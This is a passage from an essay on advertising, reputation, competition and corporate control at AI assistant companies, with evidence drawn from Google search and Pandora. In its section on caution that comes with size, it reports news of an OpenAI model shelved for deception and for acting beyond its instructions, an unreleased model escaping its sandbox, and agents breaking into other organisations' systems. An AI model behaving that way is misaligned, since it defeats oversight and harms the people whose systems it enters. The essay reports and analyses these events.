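Suppose a full load of ads halves an answer's usefulness (*δ* = 0.5), with *λ* at 0.2 and *r* at 0.1. The formulas then divide users as follows:

| Users, from least to most keen on quality | What ads change for them |
|---|---|
| First 30% | They get no useful service, with or without ads |
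| Next 40% | They gain from a fully ad-supported plan |
| Next 15% | They lose, because they see some ads and get lower quality |
| Last 15% | They lose, because the same ad-free service costs 3–5% more |

Surprisingly, the last group pays more even though they never see an ad. The plans below theirs have become worse, so threatening to downgrade no longer keeps their price low. In this model, Altman is right that ads widen access, but some of the money comes from people who pay to avoid them.

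Ji and colleagues also find that a moderate limit on ads can leave users better off in total than either a ban or no limit. Showing fewer ads makes each answer more useful, while the remaining ad revenue still gives the company a reason to provide good answers. With *δ* at 0.8, *λ* at 0.7 and *r* at 0.05, for example, a cap at 80% of the maximum ad level gives users about a quarter more value, after subtracting what they pay, than no cap, and nearly twice as much as a ban.

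This depends heavily on the numbers. In the earlier example, unlimited ads reduce users' total gain by about 8%, and a ban serves them best. The example in which the cap serves them best also assumes that a full load of ads destroys four-fifths of an answer's usefulness, far worse than a labelled box below the text. Nobody has measured *δ* or *λ* for a real assistant, and Ji and colleagues say industry practice motivates but does not establish their assumption about better answers and ad revenue. Their work is a good reason to doubt anyone who is certain that ads help or harm users overall.

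As computing gets cheaper, better answers cost less to provide, so the company in the model offers them and shows fewer ads to people on the partly ad-supported plans. Its total advertising revenue can still rise because the remaining ads are worth more.

The model describes a monopolist, so it doesn't show whether competition would lower prices or reduce ads. It also assumes that the company publishes its plans and delivers exactly what it promised. A company could instead sell a plan as having few ads and quietly let sponsors influence the answers.

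### What a good reputation is worth

Economists have a standard account of why a company might keep a promise that no court can enforce. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) assumes that managers care only about money. A company can cheat by selling a cheaply made product at the price of a good one, but its customers then find out and never come back. The company stays honest if the one-off gain from cheating is smaller than the future profit it would lose.

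Suppose a user who trusts an assistant earns the company $5 a year, and that the company treats a dollar next year as worth 90 cents today. The future profit from that user is worth

5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.9² + 5 × 0.9³ + … = 5 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = $45.

If the user is sure to discover any cheating and leave, the company shouldn't cheat for less than $45. That is nine years' profit, so few sponsors would offer that much.

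Klein and Leffler's main result is that competition keeps sellers honest only if customers pay somewhat more than cost. If rivals push the price all the way down to cost, an honest company has no future profit to lose, so it will always cheat. Klein and Leffler credit the idea to Adam Smith, who observed that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workmen because people trusted them with precious metals.

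Competition therefore helps users by giving them alternatives, but it can also weaken the company's reason to keep them. If competition cut the yearly profit in the example from $5 to $1, the future profit would be worth $9 instead of $45. Even at $5 a year, it would be worth less than $12 to a company so short of cash that it valued a dollar next year at 70 cents today. The company's only reason to be honest with a free user who costs more than they bring in is the hope that the user will become profitable, so harmless ads could make a company more careful with free users by making them worth keeping.

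Companies can also deliberately put money at risk. Klein and Leffler argue that spending on a brand signals good intentions, because the company can't recover the money if its reputation collapses. Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials are a fair example. If Anthropic later filled Claude with ads, it would have wasted the money it spent on the campaign, and OpenAI would surely publicize the reversal.

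### The chance of getting caught

The $45 loss in the example applies only if users are certain to find out. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the company expects to lose only a tenth of that, so the threat deters only cheating that would gain it less than $4.50. The limit is the same if the company cheats every year and runs the same risk each time. A sponsor who paid $5 per user per year for favourable treatment would therefore be offering enough to make cheating worthwhile, and the company would double its profit from each user until someone caught it.

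The threat shrinks further if some people stay. If only one user in five left after a scandal, the threat would deter gains of up to 90 cents. Doubling the yearly profit in the example would only double the deterrent, while lowering the chance of discovery from certain to one in a hundred would cut it by 99%. For a product as hard to judge as advice, the weakest part of the argument from reputation is the assumption that misconduct will be detected.

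Klein and Leffler avoid this difficulty by assuming that all customers learn of any cheating by the next period. Their examples are qualities such as the quietness of a motor, which buyers notice once they own one. They concede in a footnote that companies gain more from cheating when information about it spreads poorly, people forget, or uninformed customers keep arriving. All three seem likely for an assistant that gives private advice and adds hundreds of millions of users in a year.

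The same footnote contains the best argument that size helps. Your friends and family have probably bought from a large company too, so you are more likely to hear about their bad experiences. Suppose each user has a one-in-a-million chance per year of uncovering a scheme to favour sponsors. Ten million users would almost certainly expose it within a year, whereas a thousand almost certainly would not. The scheme would also need salespeople, engineers and contracts, and any of the people involved might reveal it. Rivals have a motive to look for it, as Anthropic's eagerness to criticise ChatGPT's ads suggests.

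But one user who notices something odd can't prove much. To establish a bias towards a sponsor, researchers would have to ask the assistant the same questions thousands of times and compare the answers. Experiments in which models are told to favour a sponsor give some idea of how often ordinary users notice.

Reputation should limit the number of labelled ads much better than it limits hidden influence. Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* places ad formats on a range from obvious to hidden, with OpenAI's labelled boxes at the obvious end. The company knows that users can count these ads and leave if they object to the number.

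Reputational pressure may even reward companies for hiding their ads. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which an advertising label on a product that users had asked about reduced their trust in the AI. They also cite a survey of 1,000 American users, 27% of whom said they would be less willing to let an assistant personalise its answers once it carried ads. These findings support the claim that trust is worth protecting, but a company can avoid this loss of trust by hiding its ads well.

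### The caution that comes with size

One argument is that growth makes companies more careful, because a company with a billion users attracts journalists, regulators and lawyers, and a mistake that would have embarrassed a start-up may cost it a fortune. OpenAI offered some evidence for this in September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch the following month. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had been willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

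Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI money. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes a model that was expected to be a major improvement, especially on tasks it would carry out without human help. Business customers pay well for that kind of work.

Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in August after an unreleased one escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Outside pressure had been building for weeks. TechSpot notes that little more than a week before the pause, Senator Bernie Sanders had warned AI companies that the Senate might act if they didn't slow down. It had also emerged that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.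 This sequence of events fits the idea that scrutiny makes companies more cautious, although much of the credit would go to politicians and bad publicity.

An earlier decision bears more directly on goal drift, because it concerned a product that might well have increased engagement. OpenAI indefinitely halted its plan for an "adult mode" for sexually explicit conversations. According to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot*, employees and investors had worried about the risks to minors and about users becoming emotionally dependent. Some investors seem to have opposed pursuing revenue at users' expense, which critics usually expect them to favor.

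Independent researchers welcomed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but were not much reassured. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University said such choices shouldn't depend solely on a company's voluntary process, and that outsiders need a way to find out how companies make them. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate peculiar, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

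The comparison with brakes also shows why the case has limited bearing on advertising. If an AI agent misuses someone's accounts, the person will probably notice the damage and blame the company. Under the reputation model, even managers who care only about money should therefore be cautious. A slightly biased recommendation is much harder to notice, so a company could work hard to prevent account misuse and still let advertising bias its recommendations.

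Competition can also make companies less careful. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI now argues for common rules partly because a company that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Competition pushes companies to do well on the qualities that customers compare, such as speed and skill, but a rival that skips a safeguard customers can't see may get ahead.

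### What would count against this view

If competition and reputation protect users, a company caught favouring sponsors should lose a large share of its users within months. Ad load should settle at a level that people accept and stay there after growth slows, as long as good rivals remain. This prediction about ad load is where the view differs most clearly from Doctorow's. Companies that intend to be honest should also invite outsiders to test their assistants, since a higher chance of getting caught does little harm to an honest company and makes its promises more believable.

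Both sides expect hidden faults to be worse than visible ones, so evidence that assistants give worse advice about water heaters than about code, for example, wouldn't settle the matter.

Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* argues that competition and reputation have already failed to hold companies in line. Google's search engine, Instagram and YouTube have all filled up with ads, which frustrates their users, yet all three are still successful and growing. Their defenders can answer that people put up with the ads because the products are still worth having, and that Instagram and YouTube keep people partly through the friends and performers they follow there. People don't use an AI assistant to follow anyone. If an assistant became equally crowded with ads and its users stayed, even though good rivals had fewer ads, competition would have done little for them.

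The case would be weakened even more if researchers showed that an assistant had been favouring sponsors, newspapers covered it for weeks, and a year later the company still had both its users and the sponsors' money. Even if the company had known it would be caught, it would not have been deterred. It would be just as damaging to the case if several competing assistants had done this for years without anyone noticing, because users could have switched at any time but would not have known they had a reason to.

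## The case that it depends on who pays and who controls the company

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT and Anthropic promised to keep them out of Claude. Both companies were growing fast and faced many of the same rivals, so neither growth nor competition easily explains why they chose differently. A third view is that a company's behavior depends on where its money comes from and who has the power to turn money down. If so, even a very large company can keep treating its users well, as long as its money comes from them and the people in charge are free to refuse a profitable change that would hurt users.

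### Anthropic's promise not to sell ads

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* rules out sponsored links beside a conversation, answers influenced by advertisers, and unrequested product placements. Its main example is a person who mentions sleeping badly. An assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress, habits and the bedroom, based on what might help. One that relied on ads would also have a reason to consider whether the conversation could lead to a sale. Anthropic accepts that helping the user and making a sale are often compatible, as they would be for someone with a worn-out mattress. When the two conflict, the user can't tell from the answer which aim shaped it.

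Anthropic also objects to ads kept separate from the answers, because they reward a company for prolonging conversations, when the most useful one may be short. It concedes that ads people choose to see might avoid some of these problems, but argues that advertising tends to expand once introduced, as managers build it into revenue targets and product plans. Anthropic gives no examples of this expansion, so the evidence for it has to come from earlier platforms.

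Anthropic gives up less revenue by making this promise than OpenAI would, because most of its revenue comes from businesses and it has a smaller audience than ChatGPT's to sell to advertisers. The promise is therefore weaker evidence of good character, but it fits the view that a company's behavior depends on who pays it.

Anthropic also leaves room to change its policy, saying that if it needs to revisit it, "we'll be transparent about our reasons for doing so". In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI is a much larger force than it was and makes a similar commitment to be open about when, how and why its operating principles change. Users of either product can therefore expect an explanation, which would at least give them a chance to leave, but neither company has promised that its policy will last.

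Future sales commissions could blur Anthropic's ban on advertisers' influence without any formal change to the policy. The company wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings, provided the user starts the transaction. A shop could pay Anthropic a commission on such a purchase, which would give Anthropic a financial interest in which shop Claude chose. Whether the ban covers these commissions depends on whether a shop that pays per sale counts as an advertiser.

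### Conflicts of interest without advertising

Anthropic goes too far in claiming that "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer". Most of its revenue comes from usage-based fees, so it earns more when a model uses more tokens than a task needs. The customer often can't tell whether the extra tokens were padding or whether the model used them to check its work.

Customers who pay per token also have to trust the company's count of tokens. A model can build the same word from different tokens, so "sleeping" might be two tokens, "sleep" and "ing", or eight single letters. The customer sees the same word either way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that a company that charges per token can earn more by reporting a longer split than the model used. If the company also had to publish how likely its model was to pick each token, an absurd split would stand out, and there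 is probably no efficient way to find the longest plausible one. A dishonest company could still use a rough shortcut to overcharge, which brought in significantly more money in many of the paper's tests.

The proposed remedy is to charge by the character. If every character costs the same, this is the only form of pricing that removes the reward for misreporting, and a company could adopt it without lowering its average profit margin. The company would still earn more from longer answers, since they contain more characters.

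A company could also charge for one model and run a cheaper one. The easiest way is quantization, which lowers the cost of running a model by storing its internal numbers less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) compared quantized models with the originals on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and science, and found that their scores were generally close. An auditor would need to repeat the tests many times to tell a real difference from chance, but companies limit how many requests a customer can send. A company could make detection even harder by sending only some requests to the cheaper model.

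*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) is more hopeful. Suppose a company sends a fraction ε of requests to the cheaper model, and each answer from that model gives it away with probability q. The chance that m requests all fail to expose the switch is about e^(−εqm). An auditor willing to accept a chance δ of missing it therefore needs

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

requests. In one experiment, a 4-bit copy of a small public model handled one request in ten. With prompts that allowed many different answers, q was 0.42, so about 72 requests gave a 95% chance of catching the switch. With more predictable prompts, q fell to 0.06. That was useless, because the test also raised false alarms about 5% of the time.

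This auditor had a genuine copy of the original to compare against. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their main models, so an outsider could at best notice that the answers had changed since last month, which might have an innocent explanation. The research shows what a dishonest company could do without being caught, but it isn't evidence that either company does it.

Subscriptions create a different conflict of interest. A company that depends on renewals gains from anything that keeps people subscribed. Better answers do this, but so might flattery, or saved memories that users can't transfer to a competing product. People on the free plan have even less protection, since they matter to the company's revenue only as possible subscribers.

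Paid assistants therefore have conflicts of interest too, but many of these are easier to detect than a sponsor's influence, which doesn't appear on any bill. Padding increases the bill, and a business with a large bill can compare what rival models charge to finish the same task. Secretly using a cheaper model is an exception, because it harms paying customers and is about as hard to detect as a sponsor's influence. Knowing who pays helps identify which harms to look for, but a monthly fee doesn't prove that there are none.

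### OpenAI's changes of legal form

Revenue explains which changes would be profitable. Legal structure determines who can turn them down, and OpenAI has had three structures in ten years.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors must serve its charitable purpose or a state attorney general can take them to court. A nonprofit also can't sell shares, which became a serious obstacle once OpenAI's leaders decided they needed billions of dollars for computing.

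In March 2019, OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under its nonprofit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and any returns beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI now had investors with a claim on its profits, but the nonprofit's board still controlled the company and had no legal duty to maximise their returns.

The board used its power in November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it would have had little left to control if the staff had left.

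OpenAI later planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In a restructuring completed that October, the business became a public benefit corporation, and investors' capped stakes became ordinary shares with no limit on returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, and Microsoft held about 27%. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

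The attorneys general also obtained a condition that the directors consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. A committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model. Advertising presumably falls outside the safety and security rule, so the directors may weigh the public benefit against profit when they decide how many ads to put in ChatGPT, and the law leaves the balance largely to them.

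OpenAI also wants to be able to sell shares to the public. On the day it completed the restructuring, Altman said a stock market listing was the most likely path because of how much capital the company would need. Investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026 (Ruwitch, 2026). Anthropic filed first, on 1 June, and Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, described the two companies as at the start of a race. The foundation could keep its right to choose directors after a listing, but those directors would answer to many more shareholders who care about the next quarter's results.

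### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation throughout, but users can't enforce its directors' duty to the public. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over that duty, and they must own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At the closing price on 20 November 2026, $2 million would have bought about 22,500 Anthropic shares.

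Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust because it thought this duty wasn't enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company and a growing power to choose its directors. The trust exists to serve a purpose and has no beneficiaries in the usual sense, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). At first the trust could choose one director out of five. It now chooses four out of seven, and the trustees appoint their own successors.

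When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it gave a company jointly owned by its seven founders a single special share. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, enough to elect the other three directors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that issuing more stock can't dilute this share. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they would keep their votes if they did. Their control ends once the joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the special share follows the votes of the public shareholders.

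Anthropic's largest outside investors have even less say than the public. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the company, but their shares carry no vote on general matters, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

Suppose that in 2029 Anthropic's executives wanted to put ads in Claude's free plan. They wouldn't ordinarily need a shareholder vote, because this is a business decision for managers and the board. The trust couldn't forbid the ads directly, because trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). But the trustees could choose directors who opposed the ads, and with four of the seven seats those directors could block them. If the outside shareholders wanted ads and the founders didn't, the shareholders could do little except sell their shares. The structure therefore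 protects Anthropic's promise well against investors, but less well if the founders change their minds.

How much less depends on who can override the trust, and outsiders have struggled to find that out. An earlier charter let shareholders with 85% of the votes change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, according to *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the possibility that such rules left the trust with no real authority. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found that the charter in force shortly before the listing contained no way around the trust, and supposed that the power to dissolve the trust lay in an unpublished agreement.

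The rules changed again with the listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees have a special class of stock for such cases, with votes on a few specified matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust could win a serious dispute with the founders only if enough employees sided with it. When OpenAI's board removed its chief executive in 2023, the staff sided with him.

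The trustees' independence matters for the same reason. They own no stock in the company, but one of them, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Kahn doesn't suggest that the prospect of a job influenced Cuéllar. Still, a trustee who hoped for one would have a reason to avoid annoying the executives. A waiting period between the two roles would remove that reason.

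| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The foundation chooses all of them | The trust chooses four, and the founders can elect three |
| Do those people gain if the shares rise? | The foundation does, through its stake | The founders do, but the trust doesn't |
| Who chooses their successors | The foundation's directors | The trustees choose new trustees, and the founders' control lapses when too few remain |
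| Who could override them | Attorneys general can sue the foundation | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz |

Founder control can also work against users, because founders who are free from investor pressure can behave worse than the market demands as well as better. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* notes that Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls, resisted shareholders for years when they raised concerns about children's safety. Those shareholders were on the users' side but didn't have the votes to prevail. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over the issue.

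### The need for capital

The main objection to this is that a company that needs enough money will change any structure that keeps it from raising that money. OpenAI changed its legal form in 2019 to raise billions, and again in 2025 after SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made part of a large investment conditional on a restructuring.

Anthropic now needs more money than OpenAI did on either occasion. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that Anthropic's October filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Zinner puts its total commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. If revenue stopped growing, the commitments due in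 those twelve months would slightly exceed it, before the company paid any salaries.

Suppliers can influence a company in that position without holding votes. Several of Anthropic's suppliers also own its stock, and their contracts determine when it can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner finds no sign that any of them has used those contracts to pressure the company. But founders with 50.1% of the votes still have to pay the rent, and in a bad year they might see advertising as the quickest way to raise the money.

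Defenders of these structures can reply that investors have accepted them. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and the private sale alongside it, even though it warned buyers that they would generally be unable to affect any vote. The money would cover about twenty months of payments at the current rate even if the company earned nothing. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic also took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. A company with these finances can afford to refuse money that comes with unwelcome conditions.

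The reply is persuasive as long as investors are eager to buy, but neither company has yet had to defend its structure when money was hard to find. OpenAI's history suggests that a limit on profits might be dropped before a limit on investors' control. OpenAI has removed its cap on investors' profits, while the nonprofit has kept its right to appoint directors through both restructurings. Investors seem to have minded the cap more than their lack of control.

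### Telling this view apart from the others

If the source of revenue drives goal drift, companies that make money in different ways would drift differently. Assistants that carry ads would give their worst advice about things people can buy. Companies that charge by usage would offer assistants that write longer answers and agents that take needless steps. Subscription companies would tighten limits on heavy users and make it harder to cancel. Drift would also follow a change in who pays or who controls the company, such as the arrival of a large advertising business or the departure of Anthropic's founders, whether or not the number of users had changed.

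Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic can't settle the question, because the companies differ in size as well as in revenue. OpenAI needs advertising because so many people use ChatGPT for free, and that large audience also attracts advertisers. Supporters of the first view could fairly say that growth caused the advertising, and that Anthropic has avoided it only because far fewer people use Claude for free.

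A comparison within one company would be more informative. ChatGPT shows ads on its cheaper plans but not on its more expensive ones, while the company's size, leaders and shareholders are the same for both. Researchers could ask the same model the same shopping questions thousands of times on each plan. If the answers favoured sponsors only on the plans with ads, the source of revenue would be the obvious explanation. If they favoured sponsors just as much on the ad-free plans, paying for an assistant would offer little protection against this bias.

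Evidence about control will be harder to get. The best evidence would be a case where OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust stopped something profitable that the executives wanted to do. A long period without such a case could mean that the controllers are too weak to refuse anything, or that executives don't propose what they expect the controllers to reject. Board minutes might show which, but companies seldom publish them.

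## What happened to earlier platforms as they grew

The largest AI assistants are still adding users quickly, so their history is too short to settle the disagreement. Search engines and social networks have a longer record. Some grew from a few thousand users to more than a billion, and lawsuits later forced several of the companies that run them to hand over internal emails and records of experiments.

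### Google's founders on advertising

In 1998, when Google was still a research project at Stanford, its founders, Brin and Page, wrote in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". They later came to dominate that business.

In "The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine" (1998), Sergey Brin and Larry Page described a search for "cellular phone" on their Google prototype. One of the top results was a study of how phone calls distract drivers, and they thought a search engine that sold ads to phone companies would have a hard time justifying that result to its advertisers. They also noticed that a major search engine didn't return an airline's home page for a search on the airline's name. The airline had bought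 an expensive ad on that search, which it wouldn't have needed if the search engine had worked properly.

Brin and Page expected users to punish only the most blatant bias. Open Text, an early search engine, had caused an uproar by reportedly selling the top places in its results. But they thought a search engine could probably get away with giving friendly companies a slight boost, since even experts find search engines hard to evaluate.

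Google began selling ads in 2000. It labelled them and kept them apart from the ordinary results, avoiding the practice that had got Open Text into trouble, but it was less restrained about their number. John Battelle, who had written a book about the company, returned to the founders' warning in *For What It's Worth* (2007) and complained of an "increasing creep" in the ads on Google's results pages.

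### A deliberate cut in search quality

The best evidence of how users react to worse search results comes from the US government's antitrust case against Google. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. The court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) puts Google's share of American searches at 80% in 2009 and nearly 90% in 2020. In 2021, Google paid more than $26 billion to Apple, phone makers and others, mostly to be the default search engine on their devices and browsers.

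As an experiment in 2020, Google weakened important parts of its ranking system for about three months. This lowered IS, the company's score for the quality of its search results, by one point. For comparison, Google executive Pandu Nayak testified that removing Wikipedia from the search engine would lower the score by about half a point. Google's worldwide search revenue fell by between 0.66% and 0.99%. The judge concluded that Google could make its search engine significantly worse without losing significant revenue.

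Google's advertising revenue in 2021 was more than $146 billion, so a loss of 0.66% to 0.99% would be roughly $1.0 to $1.4 billion a year, enough to justify employing many engineers to prevent it. Critics go too far when they describe the result, as they sometimes do, as proof that Google could cut quality without losing money. Nayak also warned that a much larger drop in quality could drive away disproportionately more people.

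Still, the experiment implies that Google would have profited from a change that made its results one point worse if that change had earned an extra $2 billion a year. Its users would have lost the equivalent of two Wikipedias, and most would have kept using Google.

Ryan Moulton, who had worked on Google's search rankings for more than 18 years, thinks this reading of the experiments is badly wrong. In posts collected by Search Engine Roundtable in May 2025, he argued that people search less when results get worse, that the effects the judge treated as small are large, and that he had seen "enormous user growth" from better rankings in his own work. He found it perverse that a court would treat experiments Google runs to improve its product as evidence that it has no reason to improve it.

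Moulton also objected that quality scores and growth figures are both noisy, which tends to make the link between them look weaker than it is. This is generally true, but it matters less for the 2020 experiment, in which Google deliberately made its search results worse and then measured the lost revenue. Noise in the quality score would affect the estimate of how bad the results became more than the estimate of the revenue lost.

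Moulton was defending his own work and his employer, and he first responded to an article without having seen the passage in the ruling. But he and the judge disagree less than it seems, because one percent of revenue is a lot of money to Google but gives users little protection against anything that would earn Google more.

The ruling also contains evidence in Google's favour. Judge Mehta found that Google was widely considered the best search engine, although Microsoft's Bing was about as good on desktop computers. In 2017, Google discovered that Bing delivered its first result sooner than Google did 98% of the time for certain popular searches, and it set up a project that reduced the delay. So a company with nearly 90% of the market still worked to close a speed gap with a rival that had about 6%. The judge also rejected the argument that Google's weaker privacy protections proved its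 monopoly power, because users might prefer better results to more privacy.

The clearest harm in the ruling was to advertisers. Google raised the price of its text ads well above the competitive level without considering what rivals charged, and the judge found that its exclusive deals also let it reduce the quality of those ads. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), Google hasn't challenged these findings in its appeal. They fit the stage in Doctorow's account when a platform exploits its business customers. The ruling shows that Google also had the power to treat ordinary users worse, but it contains much less evidence that Google did so.

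### The search team and the ads team

Emails from the same case show the pressure inside Google. Early in 2019, search revenue was running behind its targets, and executives declared a "code yellow", the company's term for an urgent problem. Ben Gomes, then head of search, worried that his team was becoming so involved with ads that the product would suffer. He pointed out that Google could easily increase the number of searches in ways that hurt users, for example by turning off spelling correction so that anyone who mistyped would have to search again.

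In 2020, Google put Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran its ads business, in charge of search as well, and Gomes moved to a job in education. The technology writer Ed Zitron, in *The Man Who Killed Google Search* (2024), argued that Google had by then begun letting its results get worse for the sake of growth. Google called his claim about a 2019 ranking update baseless and denied that its ads systems affect the unpaid results.

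The emails show that the search team had to deal with a revenue shortfall, as one would expect if goal drift works through internal targets. They don't prove Zitron's claim, however. Gomes listed the harmful options to argue against them, and nobody has found a message in which an executive ordered any of them.

Moulton describes a strict separation between search and ads. He set up experiments on search quality without learning how they affected advertising revenue, and he says Google tries to count the extra searches people need for the same task as a negative. His account may be entirely accurate for engineers while their managers discuss how to increase the number of searches, since engineers who never see revenue can still be working towards a target chosen by someone who does.

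The episode also gives some support to the third view, since the outcome depended partly on who ran search. Google had protected its search team from commercial pressure by custom, which its executives could change by reorganising the company.

### What the courts have ordered

In September 2025, Judge Mehta barred Google from signing exclusive deals and ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors. The order runs for six years, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*, and also covers some of Google's generative AI products. But the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and Google may still pay Apple to offer its search engine on iPhones.

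The order took effect on 3 February 2026, but MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported in May that Google had not yet handed over any data. The committee overseeing the process hadn't settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies would qualify as competitors.

Both sides have appealed. Google argues that Apple and Mozilla chose its search engine because it gave their users the best experience, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The Justice Department wants the appeals court to have the judge reconsider whether to ban payments for default status, because he acknowledged that a ban could help restore competition. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

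The remedies could eventually be a good test of why people stay with Google. If it still handled nearly 90% of searches years after losing its exclusive deals and giving rivals useful data, its claim that people simply prefer it would be much more credible. A rapid fall in its share would show that much of its users' apparent satisfaction was inertia.

### Why Google cut the ads on phones

Google has also found that showing fewer ads can make it more money. Short A/B tests miss this because users take time to learn that the ads on a crowded page aren't worth looking at. Google's researchers call this learned habit of ignoring ads "ads blindness". It is hard to measure because the page also affects how often people click.

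*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured whether seeing more ads changes how people respond to ads later. For several months, one group of users sees more ads than another. Then both groups see identical pages. If the first group now clicks on ads less often, the difference must come from what people learned during the earlier months.

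That method produces no result until the end, so the researchers added a second comparison. Each day they showed the page with more ads to a new random sample of people who normally saw the ordinary one. This sample and the long-term group saw the same page on the same day, but only the long-term group had had months to get used to it. By comparing the two groups' behavior, the researchers could track changes in users' habits as they happened.

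Users became more willing to click on ads after seeing better ones and less willing after seeing worse ones. Google adjusted its ad auction in 2011 to account for this, and later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut benefited both users and the business, and call the belief that more ads mean more money "misguided" in the long run.

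Google's decision to halve its ad load on phones is the best evidence from any large platform for the view that companies restrain themselves. Google already dominated search and depended on advertising, but it cut the ads because showing too many was costing it money. It had also paid for the kind of long experiment that an impatient company would skip.

But users restrained Google here by ignoring ads they could see, and they couldn't do that with a hidden bias in an assistant's answers. The researchers worked on Google's search ads, so they were describing their own department's success. The restraint also didn't apply on every device. In 2016, Google raised the limit on ads above the results of some commercial desktop searches from three to four, though it also removed most of the ads beside the results.

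The number of ads isn't always a good measure of harm, at least in search, where someone looking for a plumber may be happy to find an ad for one. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *What people really think about search engine ads* describes an experiment by Sahni and Zhang in which a search engine moved 17% of the ads at the top of the page to a less visible place at the side for half of the users studied. Those users didn't seem more satisfied, and over time they used the search engine less.

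### Pandora's 21-month experiment

Music is a cleaner case, because people don't play it to hear ads. Pandora, an American internet radio service, offered a free version with ads and an ad-free version for $4.99 a month. Between June 2014 and April 2016, it ran what its researchers believe was the first large, long-term randomised experiment on ad load at a digital platform. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for almost 35 million listeners.

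Pandora randomly assigned listeners to nine levels of advertising, with three, four or six breaks an hour and an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. Another large group kept the usual schedule for comparison. Everyone stayed in the same group for all 21 months. Pandora couldn't find an advertiser for every slot, so the group with the fewest ads heard about 2.7 an hour, the comparison group 3.6 and the group with the most 5.0.

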